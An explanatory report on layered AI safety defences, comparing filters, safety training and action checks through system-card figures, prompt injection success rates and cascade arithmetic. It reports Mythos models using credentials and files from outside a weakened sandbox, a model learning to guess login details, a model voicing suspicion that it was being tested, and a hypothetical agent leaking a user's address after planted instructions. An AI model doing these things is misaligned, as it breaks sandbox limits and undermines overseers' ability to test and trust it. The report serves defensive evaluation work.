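Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reports that Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 4.8% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test, compared with the 2.0% reported in July. The model was the same, but Gray Swan had expanded the test to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic had also begun to require that outside tests run with its blocking classifiers on, and these classifiers sent some requests to Opus 4.8. On the new test, the rate was 6.5% for Fable 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1.

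The classifiers had a much larger effect in a separate coding test, in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Without the probes for prompt injection, 9.26% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. But the cybersecurity classifier had sent 95% of the requests to Opus 4.8, where 9.77% of attacks succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. Opus 4.8 therefore accounts for the whole result:

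0.95 × 9.77% = 9.3%.

The result of zero for Fable 5.1 may make the model look safer than it is, because the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, and those requests may have contained stronger attacks.

The same change affected Opus 5. In July, without rerouting, 0.56% of attacks in the coding test succeeded. In September, when the classifiers sent 57% of requests to Opus 4.8, 2.68% succeeded. Someone who compared the two cards without checking the set-up could conclude that Opus 5 had become almost five times as vulnerable in less than six weeks.

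### New versions that refuse less reliably

Anthropic also tests its models on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and reports how often the answer avoids helping with the harm. The table shows results without a system prompt or added safeguards.

| Update | Harmless answers, old version | Harmless answers, new version | Increase in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 97.46% | 96.34% | 44% |
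| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 96.94% | 94.67% | 74% |

The last column compares the shares of harmful answers, which rose from 2.54% to 3.66% in the first update and from 3.06% to 5.33% in the second. Anthropic traced much of the increase to questions about illegal drugs and eating disorders. The models often tried to reduce harm but gave too much practical detail. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of Fable 5.1's failing answers discouraged drug use.

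Refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 0.35% for Opus 4.8 to 0.09% for Opus 5. This may reflect a general shift towards answering, which would have an effect similar to raising a filter's threshold. By contrast, Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card that, on coding requests related to hacking, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

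A general shift can't explain all the changes, because Opus 5 was stricter than Opus 4.8 in another test. When Anthropic asked models to carry out harmful tasks on a computer, such as compiling information about private individuals, Opus 4.8 refused 81.7% of the time and Opus 5 refused 93.75%. The next model, Mythos 5.1, refused 85.7%. An average across all these tests would hide the changes that matter to a particular service.

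The pattern continued in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), noted "noticeable slippage" on some harmlessness measures for the latest models. He wasn't worried, because most scores remained very high and he suspected that the model was often right and the grading rules wrong.

Some changes in safety are side effects of a change in style. Opus 5 explains its refusals more fully than Opus 4.8 did, which Anthropic considers an improvement, but its explanations sometimes revealed more than they should have. In one case, it declined to help with a campaign of fake social media posts, but its explanation was detailed enough to help the user anticipate how platforms detect such posts.

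### How customers' fine-tuning weakens refusals

Developers can also change a model's safety themselves by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a garden centre's past answers to customers. Several studies have found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when every example is harmless.

The toy model shows how this can happen. Harmless examples have an h of 0, so in the formula r = 6h − 3, training on them changes only the constant. If training on helpful answers lowers the constant from −3 to −5, the score for a plainly harmful request falls from 3 to 1, and the chance of refusal falls from 95% to 73%. The 6 hasn't changed, so the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before, but it is more likely to answer both.

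*DataShield* (2026) found this pattern in real models. Harmless fine-tuning left their recognition of harm intact but made them more compliant overall. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that turns recognition into refusal. This would also explain why refusals can be recovered. In the toy model, raising the constant back to −3 restores them without the model having to relearn what is harmful.

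Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the training examples have nothing to do with safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, although less than training on harmful examples did. These models are small, so the size of the effect may be different in the largest commercial models.

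*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier findings that training on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety. It notes that a filter screening training data for harmful content has nothing to detect in such examples. The choice of examples still matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning weakened safety when the harmless examples were selected because the model represented them similarly to harmful ones.

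A developer should therefore repeat the refusal tests after fine-tuning, using every input type the service accepts. If the model still recognizes harm, an activation probe might still detect requests that the fine-tuned model no longer refuses, but the probe needs retesting too.

### Why a fault in the weights takes longer to correct

A company can retrain a filter in weeks without changing the model itself, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. To correct a fault in the model's weights, the company has to find the cause, train the model again and check that the correction hasn't damaged anything else. Coding ability, tone and refusals all depend on the same weights, so it has to repeat far more tests than it would for a filter.

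During the training of Mythos 5.1, some of the simulated computer tasks accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details. The model learned to do this, and the behaviour spread to other computer tasks. Anthropic checked all the computer tasks in the training mix and removed the faulty ones from future training runs, but this couldn't undo what Mythos 5.1 had already learned.

The next version did better on a related test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (an isolated environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

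Removing the faulty tasks may have contributed to the latest drop, but it can't explain the earlier one. Compared with earlier Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often produced text expressing suspicion that it was being tested, so its behaviour in the test may not reliably indicate its behaviour in real use.

A company can change the system prompt to address a weakness while it works on a correction in training. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that updated instructions in its Claude app had largely dealt with several weaknesses in Fable 5, including some in child safety, and that it was working on them in training for future releases.

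By September, the training had produced no clear improvement in child safety. In long conversations without the app's instructions, Fable 5 behaved appropriately 88% of the time and Fable 5.1 84%, a difference within the margin of error. With the instructions, the figures were 98% and 100%. Developers who build on Claude directly don't get these instructions, and Anthropic encourages them to write similar ones.

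Filters can be corrected faster than models, but the difference is smaller than it might seem. Anthropic released its new cybersecurity classifier 18 days after the government's order, while 84 days passed between the launches of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and about 70 more before Fable 5.2. But a new model corrects a fault only if the training worked, and only for customers who switch to it.

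## Combining filters and model training when their coverage differs

A harmful request does damage only if every layer of defence misses it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." A layer's value depends on the input type, because a filter that catches nearly all harmful text may be unable to process speech.

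Suppose a service has an input filter, a guarded model trained to refuse, and an output filter. The chance that a harmful request of input type t gets through is

P(t) = m₁(t) × m₂(t) × m₃(t).

The input filter's miss rate is m₁. The model's miss rate, m₂, counts only the requests that the input filter missed, and the output filter's, m₃, counts only those that got past both earlier layers. A layer that can't read the content has a miss rate of 1, so it contributes nothing. With invented numbers:

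| Request | Input filter | Guarded model | Output filter | Gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05% |
| Audio that the input filter can't read | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1% |

Harmful audio is 20 times as likely as harmful text to get through, although the model and the output filter handle both equally well. If the model also refused spoken requests less reliably, missing 30% of the harmful ones, the share of harmful audio that gets through would rise to 3%.

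The formula assumes that every layer checks the content unless an earlier layer has already stopped it. In a cascade, the second stage checks only what the first stage flags, so harmful content gets through if either stage misses it. If the first stage misses 5% and the second misses 10% of what it receives, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% and misses 14.5%. Two filters with the same miss rates that each checked everything would miss 0.5%. A first stage that can't read audio makes the whole cascade miss all harmful audio, however good the second stage is. When Cunningham and colleagues built their cascade without a probe, they set the first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks and accepted that it would also escalate about 10% of ordinary traffic.

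### Why the weakest input type matters most

If 99% of harmful requests are text and 1% are audio, the average chance of getting through is

0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 1% = 0.06%.

An attacker who discovers the difference will send only audio, with a 1% chance of success each time. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63% with audio and 5% with text. Halving the text filter's miss rate would cut the average by 42% but wouldn't change this attacker's chance of success.

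The average across input types is still useful for unintended harm, such as dangerous advice given to a distressed user. For deliberate misuse, a company needs the figure for the input type where its protection is weakest.

Jiang and colleagues tested Seedance 2.0, a commercial video generator with its own safeguards, and found that it produced the intended harm for 34% of their harmful requests. The rate was 66% for requests that combined text, audio and video, but 6% for those that combined images, audio and video. Other generators had different weak points, so a company can't assume that its weakest combination is the same as a competitor's.

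An agent's setting can matter as much. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every prompt injection attack in a coding environment. When it used a graphical interface, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat. Those results date from February 2026 and newer models resist better, but an average of the two settings would have been inaccurate for both.

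### Why layers miss the same things

Multiplying the layers' miss rates from separate tests gives their combined miss rate only if the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of five safety techniques that each fail 1% of the time. All five fail together in one in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but in one in a hundred if they always fail on the same cases.

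Layers can fail together simply because some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are blatant and 10% are disguised. The input filter catches all the blatant ones and half the disguised ones, so its miss rate is 5%. The guarded model misses 2% of blatant requests and 50% of disguised ones, which gives it a miss rate of 6.8% when tested alone. Multiplying the two rates predicts that 0.34% of harmful requests will get past both. But only disguised requests reach the model, and it misses half of them, so the true figure is

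0.05 × 0.50 = 2.5%,

about seven times the prediction. This also changes the cost of a coverage gap. If the filter couldn't read the request at all, 6.8% would get past the model, which is less than three times the 2.5%, not twenty times. The filter was mostly catching requests that the model would have refused anyway.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this overlap on 560 AI agent actions that should have been blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but both missed it in 5.2%, so the second judge missed about half of what the first had missed. When one of these judges was paired with 174 fixed text-matching rules, which missed 13.4% alone, the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

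A layer's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to what it adds. When Yang added a set of rules for cloud computing, the rules' miss rate fell by 20%, but they caught no more of the actions that three AI judges had missed. The rules also missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a collection they weren't written for. Yang didn't test the defences against an attacker who adapted to them, and someone who knew the rules could do much more damage.

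Input and output filters can also fail together because they share training data. If a company trains both on the same labelled examples, both may miss a harm that those examples leave out. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) adds shared base models, policies and infrastructure as causes. If both filters relied on the same transcription service, for example, neither would receive a word that the service transcribed wrongly.

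Eslamimehr gives a formula for such a common cause. If γ is the chance of a problem that could make every layer fail, and the layers are otherwise independent, then

chance that all miss ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × (product of the miss rates).

With γ at 1% and the text figures from the first example, the limit is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0005 = 1.05%. The common cause could therefore do as much damage as the unread audio. Making every layer ten times better would lower the limit only to 1.00%, because the 1% from the common cause would remain.

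Models from different companies may still fail on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes research where programs written by different AI models failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance. It also cites evidence that models make more similar errors as they become more capable. Using different methods seems to help more, as with the probe and external classifier in Anthropic's cascade.

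The safest approach is to attack the whole system and measure how many attacks succeed. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards this way around Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safety training. One safeguard, a guard model, reduced the share of successful attacks from 74% to 3% on its own. Adding the other six lowered it to 2%, a difference too small for the test to confirm. Without the guard model, 57% of attacks got past the other six together, compared with the 47% expected from testing them separately.

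In the same study, a filter for unusual text and an activation probe each blocked none of 800 attack prompts. Both could inspect every prompt in full, so a layer can cover an input type completely and still have a miss rate of 100%.

Extra layers also add false positives. If three layers each wrongly stop 1% of harmless requests, independently, together they stop 1 − 0.99³ = 3.0%. Alotaibi and Ahmed's separate tests were again too optimistic. They predicted a 60% refusal rate on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, but the assembled system refused 83%.

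### What later layers can catch

When the harm is in the answer, an output filter can make up for an input filter's inability to inspect some inputs. If someone asks aloud how to poison a neighbour's dog, and the model replies with instructions in text, the output filter can block them without processing the audio. This works only if the filter can read the answer's format and finishes before the user sees the answer.

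Some answers look harmless without the question. "Two capfuls would be enough" could be about feeding a lawn or poisoning a dog. An exchange classifier can distinguish these cases because it checks the answer together with the question.

Cunningham and colleagues compared an exchange classifier with an older system that had separate input and output filters. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions.

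| | Separate filters | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Test queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |
| Production traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |

The exchange classifier had less than half the older system's rate of vulnerabilities and refused less traffic, but it cost 50% more to run. The evidence that it had fewer vulnerabilities is only suggestive, because at the older system's rate, testers would have found about four in 226,000 queries, and they would have found two or fewer by chance about a fifth of the time. The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although the researchers doubted that this made much difference.

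An exchange classifier loses its advantage if it can't read the question. If the question about the dog arrives as audio and the classifier accepts only text, it can judge only the answer, "Two capfuls would be enough." A transcript of the audio would restore most of the context.

Planted instructions are harder to catch at the output stage, because the damage may come from an action the agent takes. An agent could send the gardener's address to a stranger and still write her an accurate summary of the pesticide rules. An output filter would find nothing wrong with the summary.

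Catching this requires checking the agent's action. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a check called Safe Url, which detects when ChatGPT is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to try another way. Safe Url checks the outgoing information, so the instruction's form shouldn't matter.

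Action checks also miss some attacks. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) argues that controls on actions can't fully undo the effects of poisoned input. For example, a planted falsehood that changes only the agent's advice leaves no suspicious action to block.

### What to retest after an update

A change to any layer can alter what the others receive, so a company needs to test more than the part it changed.

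| What changes | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Only the model | Its refusals in each input type, the formats it can read, any activation probe, and the output filter on its answers |
| Only the filter | Harmful content that the old version caught, harmless traffic, and harm that the other layers miss |
| Both | Everything above, with each combination of old and new |
| The model gains an input type | The new type alone and combined with the others, all later layers, and what the service does with content the filter can't read |

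When only the model changes, the input types without a filter are the most exposed. If a new model's miss rate rises from 10% to 15%, the share of harmful text that gets through in the first example rises from 0.05% to 0.075%. For audio, it rises from 1% to 1.5%, an increase 20 times as large. A new model may also read smaller print or recognize fainter speech than the old one, which can create a coverage gap even if the accepted formats stay the same. The output filter needs retesting because its thresholds were set on the old model's style, and a new model may phrase its answers differently.

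A company can't rely on a single published score to predict the effect of a new model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. But Sonnet 5 was more resistant in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards. A developer choosing between them should test both models on the tasks and input types in their own service.

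Changing only the filter doesn't alter the model's own refusals, so the company can skip most tests of the model's other abilities. It still has to check that fixing one error hasn't caused another. After the June bypass of Fable 5, researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, according to Anthropic. Testing both versions on the same material shows what the update improved and what it made worse. The test should also include harmful material that the other layers miss, since a filter can improve, as Yang's rules did, without catching anything those layers don't already catch.

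If the model and the filter change together, an improvement in one can hide a decline in the other. In this invented example, a new filter halves the miss rate for text while a new model doubles its own:

| Harmful text that gets past both | Old model (misses 10%) | New model (misses 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter (misses 10%) | 1% | 2% |
| New filter (misses 5%) | 0.5% | 1% |

For audio that neither filter can read, the share that gets past the model has risen from 10% to 20%. The company would miss this if it tested only the old and new products, because both results would be 1%. If it tested all four combinations of filter and model, it would see the problem and learn that it would be better off pairing the new filter with the old model for now.

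When the model gains an input type before the filter does, the filter misses every harmful input of that type from the first day. Each new type also adds combinations to test. A service that accepts text, images and video has four mixtures of two or more types, and adding audio raises that to eleven. The company needs to test these mixtures because harm can come from the combination, and because simply attaching a recording can change how often a model refuses the same typed words.

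### Closing a gap or limiting the damage

A company that finds a gap can keep the content from reaching the model, make it readable to the filter, or limit the damage if harmful content gets through. The table applies these choices to the audio example, where 1% of harmful requests get through. It assumes that a transcript preserves 90% of harmful content in recognisable form, that the text filter catches 95% of what is preserved, and that a specialised audio filter would miss 20%.

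| Choice | Harmful audio that gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse audio | 0% | No voice feature |
| Convert audio to text | 0.15% | Delay, transcription fees, and loss of tone and background sound |
| Add an audio filter | 0.2% | Labelled recordings, computing power and false positives |
| Delay audio until the filter can read it | 0%, then 0.2% | A later launch |
| Restrict the agent's permissions | 1%, but with less damage | Fewer tasks done automatically |
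| Monitor afterwards | 1%, but with fewer repeats | Stored user data, and harm that has already happened |

Refusing audio would limit an attacker to text, where the chance of success is 0.05%. This is the simplest way to remove the gap in coverage for a service that doesn't need voice.

Converting speech to text is usually the best choice when the harm is in the words, because the existing text filter can start checking transcripts immediately. Conversion did slightly better than the specialised filter here only because of the assumed numbers, and it would probably do worse if the harm were in a caller's tone.

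False positives can make a specialised filter impractical. Jiang and colleagues found that GuardReasoner-Omni wrongly flagged 44% of 75 harmless requests that combined an image with audio. They also tested six models on harmless pairs of images and text that looked dangerous. The models wrongly flagged between 42.5% (the researchers' own PerceptGuard) and 78.3% of these pairs. Ordinary traffic would contain far fewer such hard cases, but a company should measure the false positive rate on its own traffic before letting a filter block anyone.

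A company can restrict a feature at launch instead of delaying it or leaving a gap in filter coverage. Fable 5 launched with a broad biology filter because, according to Anthropic, waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model "by weeks or months." A company could similarly launch audio for a few low-risk uses, such as dictation, and add others once the filter is ready.

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the harm from attacks that every filter misses. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and sometimes deals with people trying to mislead them. An employer limits the refunds rather than expecting the worker to spot every lie. If 1% of fraudulent requests succeed and the limit is $5,000, the expected loss is at most $50 per attempt. A $50 limit reduces that maximum to 50 cents even if detection doesn't improve, though honest customers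 who are owed more must wait for a person to approve the refund.

Anthropic uses similar limits in Claude in Chrome. The agent can't open certain high-risk websites, and it asks for confirmation before opening financial sites or taking actions such as downloading a file. Too many confirmation requests could lead users to approve them without reading, so a company should reserve them for actions that are hard to undo. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved,'" so limits like these will probably remain necessary.

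Monitoring afterwards can use slower, more expensive checks because nobody is waiting for an answer. A company could transcribe recordings overnight and have a large model review them. If the review detects half of all successful attacks and the company closes an attacker's account after the first detection, the attacker gets two successes per account on average. That may be tolerable for spam but not for help with a weapon, where one success could be enough.

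Monitoring also requires companies to keep data. SC Media reported that Anthropic would retain business customers' data for 30 days for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. The article quoted a warning that organisations in regulated industries need to check whether this is compatible with their legal obligations. Besides catching individual users, a company can use the attacks it finds to retrain its filters.

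### The case for relying more on filters

The main argument for filters is that companies can update them quickly. In May 2025, Anthropic described a process for fixing bypasses of its classifiers. It generates artificial examples resembling a newly found attack and trains a new classifier on them. The guarded model stays the same, so the fix can't damage its coding or writing. A company can also give trusted customers a different filter without training a second model.

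Filters also did better in Anthropic's browser test, where adding them to Opus 4.8 left far fewer successful attacks than moving to Opus 5 without safeguards did. However, the test covered one task with known kinds of attack, and the filters could read what the agent read. The results don't show how well filters would work on input types they don't cover.

Anthropic's description of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards lists access controls, the model's safety training and offline monitoring alongside classifier filters. Better safety training could let a company shrink a filter's safety margin, because fewer of the requests that got past the filter would lead to harm.

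### The case for relying more on training

Model-side safety applies, though unevenly, to everything the model reads, so its miss rate is never 1 just because a file format is unsupported. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's safety training leads it to refuse most of the attempts OpenAI knows of to make it leak private information. OpenAI adds that input filters usually miss fully developed prompt injections, because detecting one is like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

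Filters also have less computing power than the models they guard. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) points out that a filter must decide quickly, while the model can reason at length about the same request. The model may therefore work out a meaning that the filter missed.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no input filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but hide a message that takes a long computation to recover. The paper also proves that output filters can fail, even with more computing power than the model, when judging whether an answer is harmful is hard enough.

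The proof rules out a guarantee that works for every model, but it doesn't measure how often filters fail on real ones, and the researchers acknowledge that the models in their main proof behave in a contrived way. Tests of Anthropic's cascade with a probe suggest that filters can be very effective in practice. The proof also concerns filters without access to the model's internals, so it supports using activation probes as well as training.

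The layered formula helps to decide whether to improve the filters or the model next. Halving the model's miss rate would halve the harm that gets through for every input type, from 0.05% to 0.025% for text and from 1% to 0.5% for audio. Adding an audio filter that misses 20% would cut the audio figure to 0.2% and leave text unchanged. An attacker who can choose the input type would choose audio, with a 0.2% chance of success against the new filter or 0.5% against the better-trained model, so the filter should come first. After that, a second audio filter trained on the same recordings may add little, and better training becomes the stronger choice.
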